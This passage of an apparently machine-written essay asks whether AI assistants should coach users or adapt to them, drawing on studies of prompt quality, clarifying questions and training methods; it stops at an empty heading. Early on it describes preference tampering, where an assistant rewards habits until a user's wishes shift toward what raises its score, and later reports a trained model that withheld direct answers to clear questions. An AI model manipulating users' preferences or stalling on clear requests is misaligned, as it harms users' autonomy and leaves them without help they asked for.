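# Should AI assistants train their users to get better results?

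## What it means for an assistant to train its users

An AI assistant is a computer program that uses a large language model to answer requests in ordinary language. A prompt is whatever a person types or says to it, including background, examples and corrections. Answers depend heavily on prompts, so a developer can get better results by improving either the model or what people put in. An assistant trains its users when it gets better results by changing what they know, how they ask, or what they want. This training can be as ordinary as a tip about what to put in a request, but some of it is much less comfortable.

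A tenant asks an assistant for "a letter to my landlord". Her heating stopped working three weeks ago, and she has phoned about it twice. She wants a date for the repair and to stay on good terms, because her lease comes up for renewal in the spring. None of this is in the prompt, and the assistant has at least five ways to respond.

When a request leaves out what the user wants, an assistant can guess. A language model will write a fluent letter from almost no information, so a tenant who asks for a letter without saying why will still get one, perhaps a notice that she is moving out or a general complaint about repairs with blanks for the dates.

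The assistant can ask a clarifying question, which is meant to get missing information for the present task, not to teach the user. "What is the letter about, and what do you want your landlord to do?" would get most of that information here.

In silent rewriting, software between the text box and the model expands her few words into a longer instruction (formal, courteous, from a residential tenant, requesting repairs) and never shows it to her. This can improve the form of a request, but it can't add the details about the heating or the two phone calls unless earlier conversations mention them. In a case like this one, the software is therefore guessing before the request reaches the model.

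Coaching means openly telling or showing users how to give better inputs or judge outputs better, so that they can do so themselves next time. For example, an assistant might write a letter for a user and add that she would get a usable draft on the first attempt if she included the problem, the dates, the steps she has already taken and the outcome she wants. Good tutors treat such help, called scaffolding, as temporary and gradually withdraw it, which is called fading.

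Finally, the assistant can reward some habits over many sessions. Suppose it answers a user quickly and warmly when she asks for mild, standard letters, which it writes well and she rates highly, and hedges whenever she wants something firmer. She learns nothing from any single reply, but after some months she asks only for mild letters. If her wishes themselves have changed in a direction that improves the system's score, this is preference tampering.

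| What the assistant does | What changes | Does the tenant see it? | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | The answer | Only if the assistant states its assumption | One letter |
| Asks a clarifying question | The input | Yes | One letter |
| Rewrites silently | The input | No | One letter, though it can happen every time |
| Coaches | Her skill | Yes | As long as she remembers it |
| Rewards habits | Her habits, and perhaps her wishes | Hardly, since each reply looks ordinary | Months or longer, with no clear end |

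These categories overlap a little. A tenant who has been asked the same clarifying question ten times will probably start answering it in advance, so she has learned something even if no one meant to teach her. Still, only coaching users and rewarding their habits work by changing them. Whether an assistant has any reason to change its users depends on how much poor prompts worsen its results.

### The input gap

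The input gap is the difference between how well an AI performs with complete information and how well it performs with what real users give it. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes two ways prompts can fall short. A request is ambiguous if it leaves open which problem the person means, and underspecified if the problem is clear but facts needed to solve it are missing. The landlord letter has both faults. Missing facts are harder for users to fix, because they can rarely tell what the model lacks.

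The best evidence from real people comes from medicine. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), three doctors wrote ten everyday cases and revised them until all three agreed on the right course of action, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions relevant to each case. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group whose members used whatever they would use at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites.

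When the prompt contained the full text of a case, the models alone named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action and worse at naming conditions, where the control group's odds of naming a relevant one were 1.76 times higher.

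In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. So roughly 26 percentage points are lost before the model names a relevant condition, and at least another 34 are lost between the model's suggestion and the person's final answer. This split is rough because the scoring doesn't penalise wrong entries, which favours long lists, and the models offered 2.21 conditions per conversation on average while people wrote down 1.33. But it suggests that bad prompts account for less than half of the shortfall.

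The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the needed information, and in nine of those 16 the participant never added further symptoms. These participants had the whole case in writing but, like the tenant, had trouble picking out what mattered. Some also limited the model's answers by asking closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. But the model also failed in a way that lessons in prompting would not have fixed. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model sent one to emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

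Those models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them, but the gap remains. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and write long reports with citations. They first collected queries that three junior researchers had revised after an unsatisfactory answer, and found that the first attempts mostly lacked scope (a period, a place, a population), technical terms, or the user's preferences about the answer. They then removed the same kinds of detail from benchmark questions and graded the answers against the original, complete question. Removing all of it lowered scores by 26% to 65%. Most real prompts leave out less than that, but removing the scope alone lowered one agent's score from 0.79 to 0.62 on one benchmark.

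The accuracy of the citations did not fall measurably. But when a question about a drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy left out the tonsillectomy, the answer was mostly about coughing up blood. It was a good answer to the wrong problem, and a reader could easily miss the fault. *AM-Bench* (2026) found something similar for agents that carry out tasks. When the goal was vague or missing, task completion fell by 57.2 percentage points, which a user would notice. When the constraints were vague or missing, completion hardly changed, but compliance with those constraints fell by 73 points. "Don't sour things before the renewal" is one such constraint.

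Assistants currently respond to missing information mostly by guessing. On the least detailed queries, the agents that Wen and colleagues tested asked the user for clarification in 0.2% to 18% of runs, and in about half to nine-tenths of runs they gave no sign of noticing that anything was missing. Inability to notice explains only part of this. Su and Cardie (2026) found in *Knowing but Not Showing* that models often identify a question as ambiguous when asked to judge it, but answer it directly when someone simply asks it.

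Having the assistant ask the user questions helps a good deal. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomised 13,917 people through the Fitbit app among five versions of a symptom-checking agent, all on the same underlying model. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four interviewed the user. Measured against the diagnoses that participants reported from their own clinicians, the interviewing versions were on average 27.57% more accurate, though nobody had taught the users anything. This is probably the most awkward result in the literature for anyone arguing that users should be trained, because a large input gap does not by itself show that users need to learn.

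Having the assistant ask questions also has limits. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) gave three recent models four cases that each opened with a vague message, such as "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". In 9 of 12 runs, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. A short instruction to ask first reduced that to 0 of 12. But the vomiting patient was a diabetic who had skipped insulin, and even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked at the start about chronic illness or medication. With only four cases and one run per model on each, these counts are only indicative. For longer office and programming tasks, *LHAW* (2026) reports that letting agents question the user recovers some, but usually not all, of the lost performance. On one set of programming tasks, GPT-5.2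 gained 22 points from being able to ask, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing.

### When the answer is good and goes unused

The larger of the two losses in the British study came after the model had given useful information. Better prompts and clarifying questions don't reduce that loss. Doctors are a good test case because they know which facts matter and can judge the reply.

The 2026 revision of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) includes a randomised study of 101 American physicians in general practice, internal medicine and similar fields. Each physician wrote management plans for six cases adapted from real requests for specialist advice: two with conventional resources and no AI, two with a chat window to GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. The researchers graded all 606 plans against specialists' ratings of what a plan should and should not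 contain, and weighted more dangerous errors more heavily.

Access to AI improved the doctors' plans, but the assisted doctors still scored below leading models working alone. Missing input probably doesn't explain the gap, since the doctors had the case information and were competent to pass it on. In cases where they used the chat, they sent an average of 1.8 messages, and sending more was not associated with better plans. The transcripts show that GPT-5.4 made appropriate recommendations that the doctors left out of their plans. Had they adopted everything it suggested, including the bad suggestions, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and GPT-5.4 as they had used it.

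Grading may explain some of this. The scoring counted an action as missing unless the plan stated it, and a busy physician may leave out follow-up advice because it seems too obvious to write down. But a 2024 trial, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, had already shown the same pattern among 50 physicians given diagnostic cases. Those with a language model scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 16 points above the unaided group.

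People should not simply learn to defer more to an assistant, because they would then accept more of its mistakes as well as more of its correct advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), help from a model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the advice came with a citation that seemed to support it, they accepted correct advice 77% of the time instead of 34%, but when the model was wrong, they kept their own correct answer only 35% of the time instead of 92%.

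People do sometimes benefit from a model's help. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 medical students, those with a model put the right diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. One of the cases was a rare disease that nobody in the unaided group identified. Perhaps people accept advice most easily when they have no competing answer of their own.

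Asking well and judging well are separate skills, and a user can lack either. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (Du, Paluch and colleagues, 2024) describes a single patient with neck pain who consulted GPT-4 while a doctor watched. The doctor first had to suggest which symptoms to mention. GPT-4 then proposed ibuprofen, which seemed right to the patient, but the doctor objected to taking it constantly. Whether or not the doctor was right, the patient had not thought to question the advice. Similarly, the tenant may not know that the dates of her phone calls belong in the letter, and she may not be able to tell whether the finished draft claims a right she doesn't have.

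### Four views

People can accept this evidence and still disagree about what the assistant should do for the tenant. Some think coaching is part of helping, so an assistant that sees her leave out the same facts every time should tell her. Others think the assistant should do the work itself, by asking, remembering and inferring until "a letter to my landlord" is a sufficient prompt. A third view is that the tenant should decide, since she may welcome a lesson when she has time but want only the letter when her flat is freezing. A fourth is that, whatever an assistant teaches her, its training should not reward it for having changed her.

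## The view that coaching users is part of helping them

The case for telling the tenant that she keeps leaving out the dates rests first on respect for her, but also on the quality of her letters and the consequences of errors in them.

### Boosts and nudges

The argument from respect uses a distinction from public policy between nudges and boosts. A nudge steers people by changing how a choice appears to them, without removing any option or teaching them anything. An employer might enrol staff in a pension plan unless they opt out, and more of them will save because most people won't opt out. A boost builds a person's competence and works only if she cooperates. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) set out the differences between the two.

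A boost can be very small. One example is a course that taught owners of tiny businesses a physical rule instead of double-entry bookkeeping. Owners learned to keep business and household money in separate drawers, leave an IOU whenever they moved cash between them, and count the business drawer at the end of the month. This improved their financial practices more than standard accounting training did. A rule for users of AI assistants, such as "Give the problem, the dates, what you have tried and what you want", is about as small.

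Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff suggest distinguishing a boost from a nudge by taking the intervention away. If people go back to what they did before, it was probably a nudge, and if the new behaviour persists, it was more likely a boost. Suppose the assistant shows the tenant a menu of letter types with "friendly reminder" already selected. She may get a more suitable letter, but without the menu she goes back to asking for "a letter to my landlord". If the assistant tells her which four things such a letter needs, she can use that with another company's assistant or when writing the letter herself.

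A boost is supposed to respect the tenant more because it can't work without her participation. Whoever offers it has to tell her what it is for, and she can refuse. If she takes it up, that is some evidence that she wants it. Staying in a default plan is much weaker evidence, because she may simply never have got round to leaving. Boosts also prepare people for settings that no well-meaning designer controls. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff have drug companies and shops in mind, but the point also applies to assistants whose makers care more about what the tenant buys than about her.

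They leave open whether boosts work better than nudges, which they regard as an empirical question. Their examples are mostly things people want to be good at anyway, such as handling money or understanding a medical risk. Knowing how to phrase a request for one company's model isn't obviously like that. The four facts meet that standard, since a human clerk would need them too, but wording that happens to suit this year's model does not. So the argument from respect supports teaching users what any competent helper would need to know, but gives little support to teaching them a product's quirks.

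### Tool and user as one system

Coaching might also produce better letters. The classic statement of this idea is *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), a report for the research office of the US Air Force. Engelbart asked how computers could help people with complex problems. He divided the means people already have into four parts: artifacts (physical tools), language, methodology (ways of organising work towards a goal), and training, which makes a person skilled enough with the other three for them to be useful. He wrote that the system to improve is "a trained human being together with his artifacts, language, and methodology".

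On this view, judging an assistant by what it does with perfect prompts is a mistake, because no user writes perfect prompts. The American physicians whose plans fell short of what leading models wrote alone would be an example of people who had a good tool but lacked training in how to use it.

But we can't tell from the framework which part is easiest to improve. Unlike a computer in 1962, current assistants can ask a user what she meant, and the symptom checkers that interviewed people became more accurate through a change to the artifact alone. Supporters of the coaching view therefore need a reason to think the user's contribution still matters when the machine is good at learning about her.

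### When it pays to teach

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) give such a reason in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A reward function assigns each outcome a number, which here represents how much a person values that outcome. In their model, a person and a robot act in the same world and both receive the person's reward, but only she knows the reward function, so the robot has to infer it from what she does. The usual method, inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that she is doing the task as well as she can. But doing a task well can be a poor way to teach it. Someone who makes coffee efficiently while a robot watches never shows it where the spare supplies are, or what to do about a pot left on the hot plate.

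In their worked example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot knows only that θ lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The person goes first and makes two items in any mix. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person very slightly prefers staples.

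If she thinks only of her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects her to do this infers that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate is 0.25, which would make staples three times as valuable as paperclips, so it makes 90 staples. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot infers that she values the two equally, so it makes 50 of each.

| She makes | Worth to her | The robot makes | Worth to her | Total |
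|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 paperclip and 1 staple | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

She gives up 0.02 now and gains about 4 later. For any θ below 0.5, two staples lead to a total of 92(1 − θ) and one of each leads to 51, so mixing is better once θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, it stops being better above 51/92, or about 0.554. Someone who ignored the robot would mix only if θ were exactly 0.5.

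The theorem proves only that games like this exist, not that teaching always beats acting well. For someone who strongly prefers staples, the two are the same. In a simulation, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had a robot learn to navigate a grid from one demonstration. A demonstration that simply maximised reward went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while an instructive one visited both good spots, so the robot learned about both. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures. An algorithm chose these demonstrations, though, so the simulation shows how much good teaching can help but not whether people can do it.

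The result also requires a second phase. The tenant could get better letters for a long time by taking ten minutes to explain how she likes to deal with her landlord, but only if the assistant still remembers what she said after she closes the window. The model also assumes that the person already understands how the robot learns, which few users do. Coaching could give them that understanding, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that their method might help in "training humans to be better teachers".

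### Coaching people who teach robots

Roboticists have tried coaching real people. In learning from demonstration, a person shows a robot what to do instead of programming it, and beginners are rather bad at it. *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Sena and Howard, 2019) reports two experiments, with 30 and 36 people, in which feedback on their teaching made it about 169% to 180% more efficient than unguided teaching. Later studies checked whether the improvement lasts after the feedback stops, which is in effect the test for a boost.

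*Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (Zhu, Sun and Howard, 2024) reports two experiments, one with a simulated robot arm and one with a real arm, each with 32 novices. Participants taught the arm to reach a target point by drawing arrows that showed how it should move from various positions. For eight rounds, a randomly chosen half saw the correct arrow next to their own after each attempt. Everyone then taught the same skill again without guidance, and then a new skill, reaching a line.

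With the simulated arm, the coached group's error was 69% below its starting level in the last guided round and 51% below it after the guidance was removed. Error on the new skill fell by 50%. With the real arm, error was 88% below its starting level in the last guided round and fell by 77% on the new skill. The paper's headline improvement of 78.83% on the trained skill is the average of the two guided rounds, when participants still had the answers on screen. Participants were not tested again days or weeks later.

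The uncoached half made no steady progress, even though they watched the robot play back what it had learned after each phase and could see that something was wrong. Most of them kept changing the direction of their arrows and hardly touched the length, so they never corrected it. Practice and visible failure don't help much if a person is varying the wrong thing, as when a user rewords a request five times without adding the missing fact.

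Some of what users need to know to train a machine is also hard to guess. *Training People to Reward Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2025) reports an experiment in which 20 novices, half of them coached, used a slider to score a robot arm's movements. One large movement deserved the lowest possible score even though it reached the target, because the scoring penalised large movements to keep the arm's motion smooth and avoid damage. After coaching, the robot's error on the trained skill fell by 89%, while the uncoached group showed no significant change. On a new skill, the coached group's scores moved 64% closer to the ideal. The robot's error on that skill fell by 70%, but this could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). The coached users therefore applied what they had learned to the new skill, but it is unclear whether this improved the robot's performance.

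Coaching doesn't have to involve explanations. In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (Hou, Eiben and colleagues, 2025), 26 people used a joystick to teach a simulated arm to push a cube past an obstacle. For half of them, the robot asked for demonstrations from easy starting positions near the goal, then from harder ones further away. For the other half, it asked for help where it was uncertain, so the starting positions jumped around. Participants then chose their own starting positions. The robots they taught had a median success rate of 90% in the easy-to-hard group and zero in the other group. Much of this gap may come from the robots, because the two groups' robots also used different learning algorithms. It is fairer to compare each person's results before and after the guidance, and by that measure the median gain was 15 percentage points in the easy-to-hard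 group and zero in the other. Just over half of the easy-to-hard group said they had adopted the same order themselves. If this carries over to AI assistants, clarifying questions asked in a good order may teach users something even when the assistant asks them only to get the facts.

Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, gave 15 people feedback on whether a robot could physically copy their movements. Robots trained on the resulting demonstrations inserted a peg in 66% to 90% of trials, depending on the kind of feedback, while robots trained on demonstrations made without feedback never succeeded. This contrast is the largest but also the hardest to interpret, because the round without feedback always came first and the robots trained on its demonstrations used a weaker learning method.

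In the experiments by Zhu, Sun and Howard, the researchers knew the right answer in advance and could put it on the screen, but nobody has the correct prompt for a letter to a landlord. The robots also couldn't ask for what they needed in plain English, as an AI assistant can. So I would not expect gains of this size from coaching people to write prompts, which researchers have measured separately. The robot studies do support the narrower claim that beginners can quickly learn what a learning machine needs, and that many won't work it out alone.

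### Learning to check

A user who gives perfect instructions can still receive a wrong answer. The safety argument for coaching users is that someone has to notice the error, and in most everyday uses only the user can.

Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, bases its user education on a framework that Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller, two professors, developed with the company. It has four parts:

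- Delegation is deciding which work to give to an AI and which to keep.
- Description is telling it what you want, for instance by stating the goal, the format or an example.
- Discernment is judging what comes back.
- Diligence is taking responsibility for how you use the result, which includes being honest about the AI's part in it.

The tenant might decide to write the sentence about her lease renewal herself (delegation) and give the assistant the dates (description). She would then check whether the law gives her the right claimed in the draft (discernment). Her name goes at the bottom, so she is responsible for considering the consequences of sending it (diligence).

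The framework lists 24 behaviours, of which 11 are visible in a chat. For its AI Fluency Index, published in February 2026, Anthropic had a language model mark each of the 11 as present or absent in 9,830 conversations on Claude.ai. In 85.7% of them, users built on earlier replies instead of taking the first answer. These conversations contained about twice as many of the other behaviours as the rest. Users were 5.6 times as likely to question the model's reasoning in them, and four times as likely to point out missing context.

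About one in eight conversations produced an artifact, meaning a finished-looking product such as a document, a piece of code or a small app. In those conversations, people were more likely to clarify their goal (by 14.7 percentage points), specify a format (14.5) and provide examples (13.4). But they were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (3.7) or ask the model to explain its reasoning (3.1).

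This could be because a polished product makes people less suspicious, which would fit the finding that physicians accepted more wrong advice when it came with a citation. Anthropic also lists more ordinary explanations. People may test code by running it or show a draft to a colleague, and neither appears in the chat. Some artifacts, such as the layout of a web page, contain few facts to check.

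The data are correlations from one week and one product. The body of the report dates the week to January 2026 and a footnote to January 2025, presumably by mistake. The 85.7% needs care because the sample included only conversations with several exchanges, which left out people who stopped after one answer. Long conversations also give every behaviour more chances to appear, so length may explain some of the link between iterating and checking. Anthropic leaves open whether encouraging people to iterate would make them more critical.

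Even so, I think the coaching view is strongest on checking, because that part of it depends least on the weaknesses of current models. In a post about Claude Academy, its collection of courses, Anthropic concedes that habits such as describing your audience have become less important, since its newest models ask for that information when they need it. The company now puts more weight on general attitudes, including "verify in proportion to the stakes". An assistant can take over much of the work of description by asking good questions, but it can't take over discernment to the same degree, because the mistakes the user needs to catch are its own. Coaching only in description could even backfire, by helping the tenant get a more polished letter that she is less inclined to question.

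### Advice nobody asked for

The obvious objection to coaching the tenant is that she only asked for a letter. Unrequested advice takes time to read and implies that she did something wrong. If an assistant ended every reply with a tip, users would soon find the tips very annoying.

Defenders of coaching reply that this objection is to coaching that is badly timed or too long. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff note that many boosts are "just-in-time", since people are probably most willing to learn something when they need it, and that some take only a few minutes. Zhu and colleagues showed people the correct arrow straight after each attempt because they thought earlier feedback would interrupt them and later feedback would come after they had forgotten the details.

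Timing may affect how coaching feels. In the study by Takahashi and colleagues, one group held a handle that vibrated whenever their movement became too difficult for the robot to copy. When tracing circles at a steady speed, they reported significantly more effort and frustration. Another group got the same vibration plus a display to study after each movement, and reported a lower workload than the group with vibration alone. But they tended to choose the vibration as the more useful of the two. With five people in each group, the evidence is thin, but it suggests that people can find an interruption tiring and still want it.

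Feedback can also be very brief. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019), a robot used its gaze to indicate which next action it took to be correct. This let people follow what the robot was learning with little disruption, and such feedback could improve both their teaching and their understanding of what the robot could do.

With this approach, the tenant would get her letter first, then perhaps one sentence of advice. If she ignored it, the assistant would drop the subject. That seems to me a good answer to the charge that coaching is tiresome, but it only partly answers the charge that it is condescending. Unlike the tenant, the people in the robot studies had volunteered for experiments about teaching. A solicitor who left out the dates on purpose may find even one well-timed sentence presumptuous, so some people would let users choose whether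 to get advice at all.

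## The view that the assistant should adapt to the person

A solicitor who deliberately leaves dates out of a prompt doesn't need to be taught how to write one, and perhaps a tenant who wants help with a letter doesn't either. If the assistant can find out what the letter is about by asking, or remember it from an earlier conversation, teaching the tenant to write better prompts only makes up for a fault the developer should have fixed.

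### User error as a design fault

The argument for adapting the assistant to the person comes from the study of accidents. In January 2013, a ferry rammed a pier in New York and injured 80 people. The captain had switched the controls to an unusual mode because of a vibration, then tried to dock as if they were in the normal one. In *Human Error?*, the design researcher Don Norman blames poor procedures and controls that barely showed which mode they were in. Investigators attribute over 90% of industrial accidents to human error. Norman replies that 5% might be believable, but when people are blamed nearly every time, something else must be wrong. *Technology Forces Us To Do Things We're Bad At* (Norman, 2017) argues that engineers automate whatever they can and leave people to do the rest in whatever way the machine requires.

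An assistant's text box has a similar fault. Users can type anything into it, and nothing on the screen shows which facts the model lacks. People also make fairly predictable mistakes when using it. In *Why Johnny Can’t Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) gave people who were not AI experts a tool for building chatbots on GPT-3 with plain-language instructions. Participants tried whatever occurred to them, expected the model to take instructions as a person would, and generalised too readily. According to a summary on the website Chuniversiteit, none of them used the tool's feature for systematic testing.

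GPT-3 is long obsolete, but people still find prompting difficult. *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024) describes 16 people who asked an assistant for help with software. Some didn't realise that their wording affected the quality of the answer, and some dismissed written advice on prompting as "not necessary" because it was quicker to keep trying. *How to Ask the AI* (2026), a survey of prompting methods, describes prompting as a skill that can challenge experienced users.

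Another argument for adaptation is that the assistant can be in a better position than the user to notice missing information. A tenant knows the facts, but the assistant can better judge which of them a letter to a landlord needs. Doctors likewise learn to take a patient's history rather than expecting patients to arrive with one prepared. A developer can also fix a fault once for everybody, whereas users have to learn to work around it one by one. Those whose language differs most from what the system is built to handle have the most to learn, as speakers of some dialects find with speech recognition.

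Training can still be useful. Ferry captains need it however good the controls are, and Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues thought their findings mattered both for designing tools and for teaching the public about prompting. But the design argument does show that developers should try changing the product before they ask users to change.

### When a question is worth asking

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant for "a letter to my landlord", and the probability is 0.6 that she wants a repair and 0.4 that she wants to give notice. The right letter is worth 10 to her and the wrong one 2. If the assistant guesses that she wants a repair, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8. If it asks her first, she gets the right letter, and the value is 10 minus a deduction for her time and irritation. Asking is therefore better if that deduction is less than 3.2.

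That limit is the chance of a wrong guess (0.4) multiplied by the loss from one (8). Small changes to the example move it a long way:

| Situation | Guessing yields | Asking pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| The likelier reading has a probability of 0.95 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| The wrong letter is worth 9 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| There is only a 50% chance that she can answer | 6.8 | 1.6 |
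| Her answer also settles a second letter like the first | 13.6 for both | 6.4 |

The example also assumes that she is stuck with a wrong letter. If she would notice the mistake at once and correcting it would reduce the value of the result by 3, guessing would be worth 10 − 0.4 × 3 = 8.8, and asking a question would be better only if it reduced the value by less than 1.2. She would certainly spot the mistake if the letter said she was moving out of her flat. She might not notice that a letter about repairs was sharp enough to harm her relationship with the landlord before the renewal, so questions about tone and constraints can be worth more than questions about the topic.

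*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a question in the same way. It is the expected worth of the best result the assistant can produce after hearing the reply, minus the expected worth of the best it can produce without asking. If someone wants a picture of a family at breakfast, the assistant could ask what they are eating or what kind of wood the table is. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the question about the table is probably worth more. But real requests don't come with probabilities and values attached, so a model has to learn to estimate which question is worth most.

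### Training models to ask

Simply telling a model to ask questions doesn't work very well. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given this instruction either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. Training a model on examples of good questions also has problems. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a small model trained this way on software problems often asked for details already in the description.

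Both projects therefore turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Li and colleagues reward a question by how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. A separate reward or penalty depends on whether the query was ambiguous, so the model also learns when not to ask. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewards both when and what the model asks, and reports more successful tasks and shorter conversations.

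Pranav M R and colleagues tested this approach on people. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed one to 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request for an image. A second language model played the user. It had the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. The assistant's reward was the share of removed details that its final description included.

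When allowed one question per hidden detail, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the details and the trained model 78.2%. When neither could ask anything, both recovered about 14%, so the training had improved the model's questions rather than its guesses. But when the trained model could choose how many questions to ask, it usually asked too few and recovered fewer details.

Next, 76 people played 456 rounds in which they looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt to reproduce it, and answered the assistant's questions for as long as they liked. With the trained assistant, they answered 2.81 questions per round on average and finished in about 440 seconds, compared with 4.90 questions and 534 seconds with the untrained one. The images' similarity to the photograph also increased nearly twice as much, although both gains were small (0.016 and 0.0085 on a scale where identical images score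 1).

However, the questions were about 21 words longer and the answers about 17 words longer, so people read and wrote more even though they finished sooner. Counting questions therefore understates the effort they require. The participants also left out details worth asking about even though they had the photograph in front of them throughout. Having it there made the questions unusually easy to answer.

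### Rewarding the whole conversation

Most assistants guess what a user means instead of asking, partly because of how developers train them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its behaviour, and it usually scores one reply at a time. A clarifying question contains no answer, so it tends to score badly even if it would lead to a better answer two turns later.

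*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scores each candidate reply on the conversation that follows it, rather than on the reply alone. A simulated user with a set goal continues the conversation for a few turns, and the program scores how well the result meets the goal, how engaging the exchange was, and how much text it took. The reply's reward is the average score over several such simulations.

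In one example, a user wants code that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't request. In another, the assistant asks which tool the user prefers and how to handle errors. A judge looking only at the immediate reply prefers the code, but the questions score higher when simulated continuations of the conversation are judged.

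On three simulated tasks (editing documents, coding and mathematics), CollabLLM did 18.5% better on average than the best alternative. These are relative gains for a small model, and some started from very low scores. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. The study with people is more persuasive. Each of 201 people wrote a document with one of three assistants, and CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. People took longest with an untrained version of the model that was instructed to ask questions, and one complained that it kept repeating the same questions.

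CollabLLM also asked too many questions. On a test that mixed ambiguous and clear questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% before training. But it failed to answer 28% of the clear ones directly, up from about 10%. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a reward that accounts for the effort that questions demand and the user's preferences. On software and web research tasks, the resulting agents beat strong models, including GPT-5, by 16.7 points on average.

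### Health assistants that ask for context

Interviewing users made the symptom checkers more accurate, but accuracy is of little use if people find the questions tiresome and leave.

*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao et al., 2025) describes four studies at Google in which people discussed their own health concerns with an assistant. In the first study, eight of ten participants preferred a version that asked questions for four turns before answering. One said it felt more like talking to a doctor.

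In the next study, the assistant gave long answers that contained questions, and only one of ten participants answered any. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one thought they were rhetorical, just something to think about. If only one user in ten replies, the question in the landlord example is worth 0.32 instead of 3.2. The researchers eventually put the answer so far in one column and the questions in another.

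They then had 130 people try this design and an ordinary assistant, in random order and without knowing which was which. Participants preferred the questioning assistant for its helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, and how well it understood their goals and adapted to their situation. They had no clear preference on ease of use or efficiency. They also had no clear preference about which one they would choose next time, which is a little disappointing for the adaptation view, given that they found the questioning assistant more helpful. The study measured opinions, not whether the advice was right, and the two assistants differed in layout as well as behaviour.

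### Remembering the answers

Asking a question is more worthwhile if the assistant will remember the answer. In the landlord example, a question with a penalty of 5 isn't worth asking for one letter, but it is if the assistant can use the answer for two. Context from earlier turns also helps a model interpret a poor prompt. In *Conversational User-AI Intervention* (Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025), language models rewrote prompts from real chats, and most of the models did so more successfully further into a conversation. With GPT-4o-mini, the answer to the rewritten prompt beat the original answer in 68% of cases in chats of fewer than five turns and in 81% of cases in longer chats.

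There is less evidence on memory across sessions. *Promptile* (2026) describes a tool that finds preferences in a person's past prompts and offers them for reuse as fragments of text. In a study, 16 people reused almost five fragments per task on average. Several said the tool reduced the work of writing prompts, and one said it brought back useful wording they might have forgotten.

Remembered preferences can also mislead. The tenant is polite to this landlord because her lease is up for renewal, but an assistant that stores "prefers a friendly tone" may also make her letter friendly when she writes to a builder who has disappeared with her deposit. Participants in the Promptile study agreed strongly that they could change, remove or override what the tool suggested. They could do so because they saw the fragments before using them, which not every kind of memory allows.

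### When the person doesn't know yet

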